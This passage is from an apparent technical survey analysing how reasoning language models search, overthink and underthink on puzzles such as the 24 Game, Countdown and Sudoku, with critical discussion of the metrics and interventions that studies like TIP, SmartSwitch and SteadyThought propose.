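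The improved models solved more puzzles while visiting fewer states, a little over 4% of the 1,465 nodes compared with roughly 5% before. The additional puzzles they solved were probably harder, which should have increased the number of states visited, so the lower coverage here most likely reflects better choices. The improved models also solved about 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the twelve programs could solve, so they weren't limited to the searches they had learned from.

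Qin and colleagues found that a Countdown model trained to backtrack did worse than a model trained only on solutions, which used the same amount of computation to make many short, independent attempts. Long traces take more computation per token because a model relates each new token to all earlier ones. Relating tokens this way takes about 32 times as much computation for one trace of 4,096 tokens as for 32 traces of 128 tokens.

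The independent attempts did better than the backtracking model at every budget tested. But the backtracking model did better on hard Sudoku, where only about 20 of the 81 cells start filled.

Knowing the search tree helped explain the Countdown result. For each puzzle, Qin and colleagues counted the wrong final numbers a model reached before the right one. The backtracking model's counts followed those of the program that generated its training data, so it repeated that program's mistakes. The model trained on solutions usually needed fewer than ten attempts, even on puzzles where the program made many more mistakes.

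Qin and colleagues suspected that depth explained the difference between the two games, so they tested each game at a different depth. They made Countdown deeper by joining two puzzles, so that the player had to make an intermediate target on the way to the final one. The advantage of independent attempts shrank, and at some budgets it disappeared. They made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. The advantage of backtracking shrank for the larger model, but the results for the smaller one were unclear.

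A likely explanation is that an independent attempt can't repair a mistake. With three moves, starting again repeats little work. But if a board needs 50 moves, a model that chooses each move correctly 95% of the time completes it in only 8% of attempts without backtracking. Backtracking lets a model keep the correct moves before the mistake. This fits Lu and colleagues' formula, in which errors also matter more as the tree gets deeper.

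Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers changed the Countdown result. The backtracking model then solved nearly 70% of the puzzles, compared with 57% for the program it had learned from, and its mistakes no longer followed the program's pattern. The model trained on solutions improved to about 42% on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that additional ones helped little. Researchers who counted its attempts without comparing the paths would therefore overestimate how widely it explored.

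Both comparisons use very small models trained only on these games, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. They also rely on a checker to identify the correct attempt, which is easy in Countdown but not in most real problems.

### A model with explicit returns

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, use a larger version of the puzzle, which they call ChainSearch. As in the television game, each puzzle has six numbers and a target between 100 and 999, fractions and negative results are not allowed, and not every number has to be used. They trained a model with 3 million parameters on searches by a modified A*, an algorithm that always continues from the state that looks most promising. Whenever the search returns to an earlier state, the trace contains the word BACK and the full list of numbers in that state, so the parent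 of every move is certain.

A program also labels each state by whether the target can still be reached from it without going back. These labels can reveal mistakes in the training searches. In one printed example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425. The search begins with 6 × 75 = 450, goes back to the start, and then finds 10 × 50 − 75 = 425. But the state it left was viable, because 450 − 50 / (3 − 10/10) is also 425, though this solution is longer. BACK therefore shows that the search left a branch, but not that the branch was a dead end.

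Nwadike and colleagues used the labels to study whether the network's internal activity reflects being in a viable branch. They trained simple classifiers on this activity to predict whether the target was still reachable and whether the final answer would be correct. Both were predictable above chance. For final answers, the classifiers' accuracy increased over the trace and reached about 0.94 near the end, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Part of the late increase may occur because the trace often shows by then whether the model has reached the target.

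They then tried to improve the search by pushing the network's activity towards the pattern associated with correct reasoning. None of the patterns they tested consistently improved the results. The network contains information about whether its search is on track, but the experiment gives no evidence that it uses this information, in the form the classifiers found, to decide when to backtrack.

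## Overthinking, or continuing to search after finding the answer

In the invented trace for 3, 11, 11 and 12, the model reaches 24 and then tries another combination, which fails. This is a small case of overthinking, which is reasoning that continues or repeats after it has stopped contributing to the answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, measured it on a larger scale. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied four-in-a-row.) They tested QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have long since superseded, so their figures describe early reasoning models.

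In the paper's best-known example, QwQ-32B-Preview was asked "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" and gave the same answer, 5, thirteen times. It stated the sum, broke it into smaller steps, counted objects, subtracted to check, and eventually converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

### Measuring what comes after the answer

Chen, Xu and colleagues define a solution as any part of a response that explicitly contains an answer, and used Llama-3.3-70B to split responses into solutions. On three sets of mathematics problems, ranging from elementary school to high-school competition level, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 3.1 to 3.5 solutions per problem and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.3 to 4.5. On MATH500, the hardest set, both models gave more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones, although their responses to hard problems were longer.

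Among responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct in more than 92%. To measure how much text followed it, they use

outcome efficiency = tokens up to the first correct answer ÷ all tokens

A response with no correct answer scores zero, and the published figures are averages over all problems. For 2 + 3, the first solution took 39 of the 901 tokens, so the outcome efficiency is 39/901 = 4.3%.

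Later solutions could still be worth something if they approach the problem differently. A second measure therefore ignores correctness and looks for variety:

process efficiency = tokens in solutions that use a new strategy ÷ all tokens

GPT-4o sorted the thirteen solutions into seven strategies. The first solution in each group counts as new, and these seven solutions contain 39 + 109 + 39 + 29 + 29 + 19 + 59 = 323 of the 901 tokens, or 35.8%. The measure is generous, since converting to other number systems counts as a new strategy.

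Outcome efficiency depends on both how often the model is right and how soon it stops. Llama-3.3-70B gives only one solution per problem, so its outcome efficiency on MATH500 equals its accuracy, 75.4%. Dividing a model's outcome efficiency by its accuracy roughly separates the two factors. The last column of this table shows the result for QwQ-32B-Preview. AIME24 is a set of much harder competition problems.

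| Problems | Accuracy | Outcome efficiency | Tokens up to the first correct answer, solved problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV (elementary school) | 96.9% | 41.9% | about 43% |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 94.8% | 50.7% | about 53% |
| MATH500 | 93.0% | 52.3% | about 56% |
| AIME24 | 46.7% | 38.4% | about 82% |

By the published score, the model was least efficient on AIME24. But that score is low because the model failed half the problems. When it did solve one, it seems to have spent less than a fifth of its tokens after the answer, compared with more than half on the elementary problems. (The division is approximate because the formula counts a response as correct if any of its solutions is, even when the final answer is wrong.)

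### Counting attempts instead of tokens

Zeng and colleagues count completed attempts, using their list of jumps between nodes:

overthinking rate = attempts after the first correct one ÷ all attempts

For the invented trace, this measure is 1/4. If each calculation takes up the same amount of text, the trace's outcome efficiency is 8/11, so 27% of the text comes after the answer, close to the 1/4 above.

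The overthinking rate and outcome efficiency can also disagree completely, because a return that the extractor labels as verification doesn't count as an attempt. If the extractor treated the twelve later solutions for 2 + 3 as checks, the overthinking rate would be 0, but if it treated them as new attempts, the rate would be 12/13, or 92%. The outcome efficiency is 4.3% in both cases.

Zeng and colleagues found overthinking in all five reasoning models they compared: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Grok 3 Mini Beta, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the 24 Game, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B overthought more than two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B. This is weaker evidence of wasteful search than it seems, because the reasoning models also solved more puzzles, and by this definition a model can overthink only after it has found a correct solution.

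*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) starts from a simpler definition of overthinking, based on response length. This definition doesn't require dividing the text into attempts, but it can't distinguish searching from waste, and neither can the redundancy ratio in the 24 Game.

### Stopping without an answer key

Both of the more detailed measures depend on identifying the first correct attempt. The researcher has this information, but the model didn't when it generated the trace, so some of what these measures count as overthinking is reasonable checking.

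The 92% figure means that in up to 8% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was wrong and a later one was right. A model that always stopped at its first solution would save many tokens but lose these corrections. QwQ-32B-Preview has an accuracy of 93.0% on MATH500, so losing 8% of its correct answers would lower its accuracy by about 7 percentage points and double its error rate.

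The reasonable amount of checking depends on the task. In the 24 Game, a model can confirm an answer by recalculating one expression and checking that it uses the puzzle's numbers. Once it has done that carefully, further search adds nothing. Competition problems rarely offer such a test. An answer may follow correctly from a misread question, so a solution by a different method is better evidence than a second one by the same method. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that the second solution often checks the first using the same strategy, while the third more often tries a new one. The third is probably the more useful check, although both count as waste under the outcome efficiency metric.

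### Where correct solutions appear as puzzles get harder

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) varied difficulty more systematically, using four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involve swapping rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river, and restacking blocks. A simulator checked both the final answers and the solutions that appeared within the traces. Models could use up to about 64,000 tokens, and the researchers took 25 samples from each model at each size.

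On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to find the correct solution early and then keep exploring incorrect ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it found the correct solution later, after many wrong attempts. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution, and it often settled on an early wrong answer and spent its remaining tokens without recovering.

This agrees with the table above, where continued search takes up a smaller share of the trace as problems get harder. It also shows the limits of outcome efficiency and the overthinking rate, neither of which measures the tokens wasted when a trace continues with a wrong answer. A trace that does so for thousands of tokens wastes more than one that checks a right answer twice.

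Larger puzzles have longer solutions, which could explain part of the shift from early to late. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks needs at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. If writing out a solution takes half the trace, the first correct one can't be finished before the halfway point.

The study's broader claim, that reasoning models collapse beyond a certain difficulty, attracted more criticism. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short response that one author says Claude Opus mostly wrote, objects that the tests don't separate reasoning ability from limits on output, that some of the puzzles have no solution, and that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty.

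The first two objections have some merit for large puzzles. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, which wouldn't fit into 64,000 tokens even at three tokens per move. In the river puzzle, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people whenever there were more than three pairs, but that boat can't get everyone across when there are six or more pairs. No trace could contain a correct solution to such a puzzle, so we can't infer anything about a model's search from its failure to find one.

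Output limits may not explain everything, though. Shojaee and colleagues observed that models began to think less as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models were still well below the output limit. The *Comment* takes this as a sign that models have some awareness of their limits and stop early. We can't tell from the token counts alone which account is right.

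Neither objection applies to the finding about easy puzzles, which take only a few moves to solve. On these, the models' versions without extended thinking did as well as the thinking versions or better, and used fewer tokens. The long traces were therefore mostly unnecessary, even if the continued search did no harm.

### Kinds of repetition in Qwen3-8B

None of these studies distinguishes between the things a model might be doing when it continues. Li and colleagues do, because their engine can compare each step with earlier states. They analysed 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B on the 24 Game, logic puzzles and planning problems. Four of their categories are forms of repetition, and a fifth covers what the model does after it has a complete answer.

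| Category | What the model does | Share of all tokens | Odds ratio for a wrong answer | Same, within one problem | Median steps back, 24 Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation | derives a result it already has | 1.0% | 0.98 | 1.49 | 70 |
| Derivation after rejection | continues from a hypothesis it has rejected | 1.0% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 79 |
| Redundant re-verification | checks a result again when nothing relevant has changed | 1.2% | 0.37 | 0.48 | 15 |
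| Subgoal churn | takes up a subgoal again without having made progress on it | 0.2% | 1.28 | 1.24 | 82 |
| Post-answer attempt | searches elsewhere or re-checks while holding a correct, complete answer | 0.2% | 0.08 | 0.14 | not given |

The odds of a wrong answer are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. The first odds ratio compares traces with the behaviour to traces without it that are of similar length and on the same task. A ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high with the behaviour, and 1 means there is no difference. The second ratio compares only traces for the same problem. The ratios of 0.98, 0.90 and 1.24 are statistically indistinguishable from 1.

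The token shares cover only steps labelled as post-answer attempts, which is why they are far smaller than the shares in earlier results, where about half of a response came after the answer. Li and colleagues also report that in correct 24 Game traces, 57% of tokens came after the first complete correct solution, close to what Chen, Xu and colleagues found for older models. The labelled steps make up less than 1% of the 24 Game tokens, so most of the text after a solution must be other material, such as first checks, new combinations and remarks.

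The model often re-derives a result long after first deriving it. In one trace for 1, 2, 7 and 10, it computed 10 × 2 = 20 at step 8 and again at step 123. Between the original and a typical re-derivation in the 24 Game, the model switched branches 12 times and closed 7. A program that compares only neighbouring sentences would miss these repeats. Repeated checks are closer together. With 1, 1, 1 and 8, the model checked 8 × (1 + 1 + 1) six times within eleven steps.

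The repetition seldom changed anything. A repeated check reversed the earlier verdict in 0.8% of cases in the 24 Game and 4.9% on the planning problems. When the model re-derived a result in the 24 Game, its later work built on the new copy in only 3% of cases. Returns to rejected hypotheses were easier to justify, because the model had been wrong to reject the hypothesis in 22% of them. Even then, the rebuilt result ended up in the final answer only 2% of the time.

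### What the odds ratio of 0.08 means

A trace can contain a post-answer attempt only after it has reached a correct answer, so the traces without such attempts include all those that never found the answer. The table's 0.08 for post-answer attempts therefore can't show that looking for another solution protects a model against wrong answers.

Suppose that 80 of 100 traces find a correct solution and 20 never do. Of the 80, 40 continue searching and 4 of those end with a wrong answer, while the other 40 stop and only 1 ends with a wrong answer. Continued search therefore leads to more wrong answers among traces that found a correct solution. But a comparison across all 100 traces also puts the 20 that never found one in the group without continued search. That group then has 21 wrong answers and 39 right ones, compared with 4 wrong and 36 right in the group with continued search. The odds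 ratio for a wrong answer is (4/36) ÷ (21/39) = 0.21, so continued search appears to reduce errors when it actually increases them.

Comparing traces for the same problem raises the published odds ratio only from 0.08 to 0.14, because one trace can find a solution that another misses. A fairer comparison would include only traces that found a correct solution at some point, and the published percentages allow a rough version of this for the 24 Game. Among failing traces that had found a correct solution, 62% contained a post-answer attempt. About 57% of all traces contained one, which implies that roughly 68% of correct traces did, if answers in an unreadable format count as failures. These figures give an odds ratio of about 0.8, so most of the apparent protection against failure disappears.

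Li and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that these attempts reduce accuracy. They point out that in most failing traces that held a correct solution, the model later committed to a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. But this is almost true by definition, since the traces were chosen because they failed. Still, 31% of the failing 24 Game traces had contained a correct solution. If the model had stopped there each time, its accuracy could have risen from 78% to about 85%. The figures don't show how much of that lost accuracy was due to the further attempts.

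The low ratio of 0.37 for redundant re-verification has a similar problem. A model has more reason to check a promising result repeatedly, so the ratio may reflect the quality of the result rather than any benefit from the checks.

The labels are also uncertain. Four language-processing researchers reviewed a sample of flagged steps, with one person judging each step. They confirmed 33 of 43 post-answer attempts (77%) and 28 of the 44 repetitions they could decide on (64%). A method that compares embeddings of neighbouring sentences did almost as well on repetitions (62%). Tracking the state of the puzzle helps much more with post-answer attempts, where a method designed to detect redundant text after the answer reached only 11%.

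Some disagreement about repetition came from different definitions of it. In a follow-up, one reviewer also counted 16 of 25 restatements of the model's own results as repetition, whereas Li and colleagues classify restatements separately from new derivations.

### Whether the extra reasoning can be removed

If continued search contributes nothing, removing it should leave accuracy unchanged. Chen, Xu and colleagues came close to testing this by retraining QwQ-32B-Preview on shortened versions of its own correct responses. One version of the training data ended each response at the first correct solution, and another kept a second correct solution as a check.

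On MATH500, the model trained to stop at the first correct solution used 58% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. With one check kept, it used 45% fewer tokens and scored 92.8%. This is consistent with a first check being more useful than later ones, but the evidence is weak because the 2-point drop amounts to 10 problems out of 500.

On AIME24, the retrained version with one check used 46% fewer tokens, although less than a fifth of the tokens in solved problems had come after the first correct answer. Retraining must therefore have also shortened other parts of the responses, including the search for the answer. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem.

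Repetition before the answer may be harder to remove safely. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhen and colleagues in which removing it reduced accuracy, and they suggest that the label "redundant" was too coarse.

Their own 2026 study estimates how much repetition contributed to traces running out of tokens, though it doesn't delete anything and rerun the model. For each of 441 traces that ran out, they took a completed trace for the same problem and calculated how much useful work the unfinished one still lacked. The tokens used on repetition would have been enough for that work in only 2% of the traces. The estimate assumes that the model would have used the freed tokens as productively as it did in the completed trace.

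The figure is low because nearly all the unfinished traces had already produced as much non-repetitive work as the completed ones. Much of that work was in dead branches. In the 24 Game, unfinished traces spent 46% of their tokens on new steps in such branches, compared with 32% for traces that reached an answer.

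## Underthinking, or leaving a promising branch too soon

A model can also lose a solution by underthinking, which means abandoning a viable branch before working it out. Qwen3-8B did this with 1, 7, 8 and 12 when it stopped trying to make a 2 to multiply by 12.

The best-known study of underthinking is *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025). They mainly studied two early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview (November 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). The test problems came from MATH500, AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

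To divide a response into thoughts, the researchers read QwQ-32B-Preview's responses and collected expressions that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively". Llama-3.3-70B then looked for these expressions in each response and judged whether each one marked a real change or was only a stylistic habit. This removes many false alarms but misses changes of approach that aren't marked by such an expression.

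### More switching in wrong answers

On AIME 2024, wrong answers contained on average 418% more thought switches than right ones and 225% more tokens. That is about 5.2 times as many switches in 3.3 times as much text, so the models switched roughly 1.6 times as often per token. Much of the difference in switches comes from wrong answers being longer.

Difficulty could explain much of the rest. Wang and colleagues found that the number of thoughts rose with the difficulty level of MATH500 problems, and models fail harder problems more often. Suppose a model switches 5 times on every easy problem and gets 90% of them right, but switches 20 times on every hard problem and gets 30% right. With equal numbers of each, its right answers average 8.75 switches and its wrong answers about 18, even though switching has no effect on whether it solves a problem. Failure can also cause switching, because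 a model that hasn't found an answer may try another approach.

A switch is a mistake only if the branch the model left could have led to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues therefore used two smaller models, both trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, to judge every thought. Each judge received the problem, the thought and the correct answer, and rated its confidence that it could solve the problem by continuing the thought. A thought counted as promising if either judge gave it the top rating. By this standard, over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one promising thought, often among the first few.

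The judges' error rate makes this figure hard to interpret. The researchers tested the judges on the final thoughts of 90 responses, counting a thought as good if the answer was correct. The judges were right about 82.9% of the good thoughts and 81.8% of the bad ones, so they labeled about 18% of the bad thoughts promising. If these errors were independent, there would be a 70% chance that the judges would label at least one thought promising in a response with six bad thoughts and no good ones.

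The error rate may also differ for abandoned thoughts. A judge can usually compare the answer in a final thought with the correct one, but an abandoned thought often stops before reaching an answer. A judge given the correct answer may then find a way to finish the thought that the original model would not have found.

### The underthinking score

The underthinking score uses these judgments to measure how much text follows the first promising thought. For a single wrong answer,

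underthinking score = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first promising thought ÷ all tokens)

A wrong answer without a promising thought scores 0, and the published figures are averages over all wrong answers. In the paper's main example, QwQ-32B-Preview's response to a problem with two equations that resemble ellipses contains 25 thoughts and ends in a guess. The judges labeled the first thought promising. It ended after 411 of the response's 7,681 tokens, so the score is 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946.

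If the model's only other wrong answer had no promising thought, its average would fall to 0.473. It would fall because the model never found a good approach to the second problem, even though a lower score is supposed to be better. The score also doesn't reflect what happened after the promising thought, so a model that dropped the idea after one line can get the same score as one that later returned to it and made an arithmetic mistake.

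On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 0.650 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.370, but these averages cover only 16 and 8 wrong answers, respectively. On the hardest MATH500 problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than QwQ-32B-Preview (0.654 versus 0.582), although it solved more of them.

### A penalty on switching

If models switch too often, making them switch less should help. Wang and colleagues tested this with a penalty called TIP, which makes words such as "alternatively" less likely during the first 600 tokens of each thought. TIP leaves the model itself unchanged but subtracts 3 from the raw scores the network gives these words, which divides their odds by about 20. The researchers chose the settings on older AIME problems and generated 32 responses to each test problem.

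| Model and problems | Accuracy without → with penalty | Switch words per response |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

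Accuracy rose in all five comparisons, but it rose most where the number of switch words fell least. On GPQA Diamond, the model used about a third as many switch words, and accuracy rose only 1.5 points. If fewer switches caused the improvement, we would expect larger drops in switch words to come with larger gains in accuracy.

The underthinking score doesn't help explain the gain either. For this experiment, the researchers scored correct answers as 0, so higher accuracy lowers the score by itself. QwQ-32B-Preview's score on AIME 2024 dropped from 0.406 to 0.358. Dividing each figure by the share of wrong answers gives an average per wrong answer of 0.66 before and 0.64 after, so the remaining wrong answers showed almost as much underthinking as before.

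### Testing whether the abandoned branch was viable

Free-form mathematics often has no clear test for a dead branch. A true but useless remark doesn't prevent a solution, because the solver can ignore it and continue. In the 24 Game, combining two numbers uses them up, so a branch can be dead even though every calculation in it is correct. A program can check whether the remaining numbers can still make 24.

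Li and colleagues apply this test to the state their engine stores at each node. For the logic puzzles, the program checks whether a branch agrees with the puzzle's only solution. For the planning problems, it looks for a plan from the current situation. Leaving a branch that can't lead to a solution counts as justified, whatever words the model uses.

About half of the steps flagged by switch words left a branch that was already dead (47% in the 24 Game and 58% in the logic puzzles). Only about 3% of the flagged steps met the study's definition of abandoning a branch or a subgoal, which requires more than a switch word in a viable state. For instance, the starting numbers of a solvable puzzle are always viable, but a model that mentions a second opening move before working on the first hasn't abandoned anything.

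Switch words also missed about three quarters of the abandonments that the engine found. In the 24 Game, the model explicitly closed the branch in only 9.5% of abandonments, or 11.2% by a second count that the researchers have not yet reconciled with the first. In the rest, it began something else.

The trace for 1, 7, 8 and 12 is one of these. After failing to make a 2, the model writes "Let me think", and two steps later it computes 12 − 8 = 4. The program correctly flags the model for leaving a promising branch, because 12 × (8 − 7 + 1) = 24. But the puzzle can still be solved from the new branch, since 4 × (7 − 1) is also 24.

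### What abandonment costs

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways Qwen3-8B can abandon a viable branch. In this table, the detour is the share of a trace's tokens between leaving a branch and returning to it. If the model never returns, the detour runs to the end of the trace.

| Category | What the model does | Share of traces | Median detour | Odds ratio for a wrong answer | Same, within one problem |
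|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch abandonment | leaves a hypothesis that could still lead to a solution | 47% | 20.8% | 1.07 | 0.83 |
| Subgoal abandonment | drops a goal it could still reach, such as making a 2, and never completes it | 16% | 46.7% | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| False rejection | rules out a viable hypothesis for a false reason | 30% | 37.5% | 0.87 | 1.03 |

Neither the ratio of 1.07 nor any of the three within-problem ratios differs significantly from 1. The study therefore concludes that abandoning a viable branch uses extra tokens but does not reduce accuracy, because the model usually reaches the answer anyway.

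In the 24 Game, the model returned to the abandoned branch in 71% of cases, and the median detour took up 12.5% of the trace. On the planning problems, it returned in only 22% of cases, and the median detour took up 37.6% of the trace.

A false rejection is harder to undo. In the 24 Game, the model returned to only 18% of the viable branches it had rejected, and on the planning problems to 1.5%. Stating a verdict seems to matter, perhaps because the model treats its own earlier statement as settled. (DeepSeek-R1's mistaken objection about using 10 twice would not count as a false rejection, because the branch was dead anyway.)

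Detours can include useful work, such as the solution itself when a model leaves one viable branch and solves the puzzle in another. Models rarely return after a false rejection, so the median of 37.5% for these cases mostly reflects how much of the trace was left at that point. Li and colleagues caution that detours can overlap and that the figures don't show what caused the later work.

The odds ratios also understate how harmful abandonment is, because the traces without an abandonment include those that never found a viable branch to abandon. The odds ratio for attempts after a correct answer has the same problem.

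The average of 1.07 also hides a difference between tasks. Traces with a branch abandonment were significantly less likely to end in a wrong answer in the 24 Game and more likely to on the planning problems. In the 24 Game, an abandonment may simply indicate that the model was exploring viable branches. It would be fairer to compare traces that left a viable branch with traces that stayed in the same branch.

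On matched problems, Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 32B abandoned branches at about the same rate per step, but false rejections became rarer between 1.7B and 8B.

### Why experts confirmed so few abandonments

These results depend on the flags being correct, and the expert review gives little support for that. One of the four reviewers judged each flagged step on whether the model was really leaving an attempt and whether that attempt could still have worked. Among steps flagged by tracking the state of the puzzle, reviewers confirmed 14 of the 44 they could decide on (32%), compared with 12 of 44 (27%) among steps flagged by switch words. A difference of two steps doesn't show that tracking the state works better.

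The low figure has at least two possible explanations. The engine's viability test is exact for a given state, but a parser error can give it the wrong state. The engine may also count a branch as abandoned when the model has only paused to express doubt and is still working on it.

The reviewers may instead have been wrong about viability. A person reading a few lines of a trace can easily overlook that 1, 7 and 8 make 2, as the model did. In 11 cases, the reviewers first said the text didn't show whether the attempt could still work. After seeing the engine's record of the branch, they decided 9 of these and agreed with the program on 7. That suggests the text was often insufficient, but the researchers showed the record only for the undecided cases, so we don't know how many of their other rejections the reviewers would have reversed after seeing it.

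For the state-tracking method, this means that a single flag is weak evidence that the model made a mistake. The averages in the table above are also less certain. If many flagged traces contain no real abandonment, the odds ratio moves towards 1, which could hide a harmful effect.

The implications are worse for switch words, because TIP penalizes all of them. The viability test and the reviewers both suggest that many of these switches are justified. The modest accuracy gains are consistent with this, since a penalty that prevents some mistakes and some useful switches would have a small net effect.

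### Going back, or learning to stay

Two later methods try to discourage only the switches that leave a promising thought. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) intervenes while the model is writing. When a phrase such as "alternatively" appears, a second model rates the thought before it. If the rating is above 0.70, the program replaces the switch with a prompt telling the model that the earlier idea seems promising and not to give up easily. It does this at most three times per problem.

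In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) change the model itself. They look for places where it switches thoughts in its responses to training problems, using marker phrases and points where the model is unusually uncertain about the next word. For each thought before a switch, they give the model only the question and that thought, and suppress words such as "wait" and "but" until it reaches an answer. If the answer is correct, they train the model to prefer this direct continuation over what it originally wrote.

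Both studies tested R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2024. The figures for TIP come from Peng and colleagues, who ran it for comparison.

| Method | What it changes | Evidence that a thought is promising | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP | the odds of switch words | none | 27.5% → 30.4% | −2% |
| SmartSwitch | the text, by going back and adding a prompt | a rating from another model | 28.9% → 40.0% | −10% |
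| SteadyThought | the model, by training | a correct answer after continuing from it | 27.5% → 30.8% | −33% |

SmartSwitch has by far the largest gain, and it also improved accuracy for the four larger models. But the result depends on a threshold of exactly 0.70. At 0.69 or 0.71, the 1.5B model scored 30.0%, barely above its normal result. QwQ-32B scored 86.7% at 0.70 but 73.3% at either 0.69 or 0.71, below the 79.5% it scored without intervention. If the ratings measured how promising a thought was, such a small change in the threshold should have little effect.

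The figures may also be less precise than they appear. Zhang and colleagues describe them as averages over 32 responses per problem, but all five SmartSwitch scores on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 correspond to a whole number of solved problems. That would be unlikely for such averages. If the scores come from single runs, the 10-point drop at 0.69 amounts to three problems.

Choosing when to intervene seems to matter. On AIME 2025, intervening at every switch, up to the same limit of three interventions, gave 18.9%, compared with 20.0% for the unmodified model. The choice of rating model mattered just as much. The one used in the main experiments gave 36.7%, while three others gave between 21.1% and 24.8%.

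SteadyThought's clearest effect is to shorten responses. For four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, responses became 19% to 35% shorter and accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 points, averaged over two sets of mathematics problems, AIME 2024, and a set of programming problems. The 4.0-point gain, for Qwen3-8B, came mostly from programming and was about 1.5 points without those problems. TIP also raised this model's programming score by 9 points while hardly changing the length, so the programming gain may have little to do with choosing the right switches.

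The responses could also be shorter simply because the continuations that the model learns to prefer are usually much shorter than the ones it learns to avoid. The training method adjusts for length, but when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B only to imitate the preferred continuations, its responses to MATH-500 problems also became 36% shorter.

### Whether the branches kept open were viable

Neither study tests this directly. SmartSwitch relies on a rating of the reasoning so far, but correct reasoning can still lead to a dead end, as 11 + 11 = 22 does in the puzzle with 3, 11, 11 and 12. Zhang and colleagues also measure underthinking by counting thoughts of fewer than 100 tokens, which counts a model as underthinking if it recognizes a dead end quickly but not if it spends 200 tokens on it.

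SteadyThought comes closer to showing that a thought was viable, because the model reached the correct answer from it. But the model also had the whole question, so it might have solved the problem without the thought or by silently starting again. Comparing its success with and without the thought could rule this out. SteadyThought's check also applies only to training examples, so it doesn't show that the branches the trained model stays in on new problems are viable.

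They also tested the opposite risk, that training would make the models stay in bad branches. They collected responses in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the first thought to be wrong, and had the models continue from that point. After training, the 1.5B model recovered in 20.3% of cases, up from 13.2%, and Qwen3-8B in 26.6%, up from 23.5%. Training doesn't seem to have made the models stay with a bad first thought, at least where the judge could recognize one.

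A test on the 24 Game or Countdown could be more conclusive, because a program could label every switch that an intervention prevents as leaving a viable branch or a dead one. The researchers could then count how many of the prevented switches would have left a viable branch. Li and colleagues suggest a related change to TIP. In the 24 Game, Qwen3-8B typically abandons a branch just after opening it, before trying or checking anything there. A classifier using the state of the search could distinguish these moments from comparable steps with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They propose applying the penalty only at such moments, but have not yet tested whether this improves the answers.

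## How the shape of the tree relates to success

Overthinking and underthinking are specific ways a search can go wrong. Several research groups have studied more broadly whether the shape of a tree predicts a correct answer. Problem difficulty complicates all of their results, as it does for thought switches. Models branch more on hard problems and also fail more of them, so the shape of a tree can help predict errors without contributing to them.

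### Predicting correctness from a tree

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, trained a classifier to predict from a tree whether the answer was correct. Their extractor, LCoT2Tree (for "long chain-of-thought to tree"), works in five stages:

1. DeepSeek-V3 condenses the trace into a numbered sketch of the steps that advance the solution, leaving out backtracking and checks.
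2. A program cuts the trace into thoughts at marker words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
3. DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch.
4. DeepSeek-V3 labels each thought as a continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification of the thought before it.
5. A program builds the tree. If a thought belongs to a later step than the newest node, it goes below that node. Otherwise, the program goes back to the most recent node one step earlier in the sketch and starts a new branch there.

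Depth in these trees therefore measures progress along the sketch. If the newest node is at step 3 and the next thought covers steps 1 to 3 again, the program returns to the root and adds a chain of three nodes. Failed attempts fit this scheme poorly. For the invented trace with 3, 11, 11 and 12, the sketch would contain only 11/11, 3 − 1 and 2 × 12, but the prompt still requires matching the failed attempt 11 + 11 = 22 to a step, presumably the first.

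Jiang and colleagues used 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses from each of five reasoning models on each of four benchmarks, so guessing would be right half the time. They gave the trees to a graph neural network, which passes information along the lines between nodes, to classify each response as correct or incorrect. For comparison, a simpler classifier used only the length of the response. This table averages their results over the five models.

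| Benchmark | Length alone | Tree | Gain in points |
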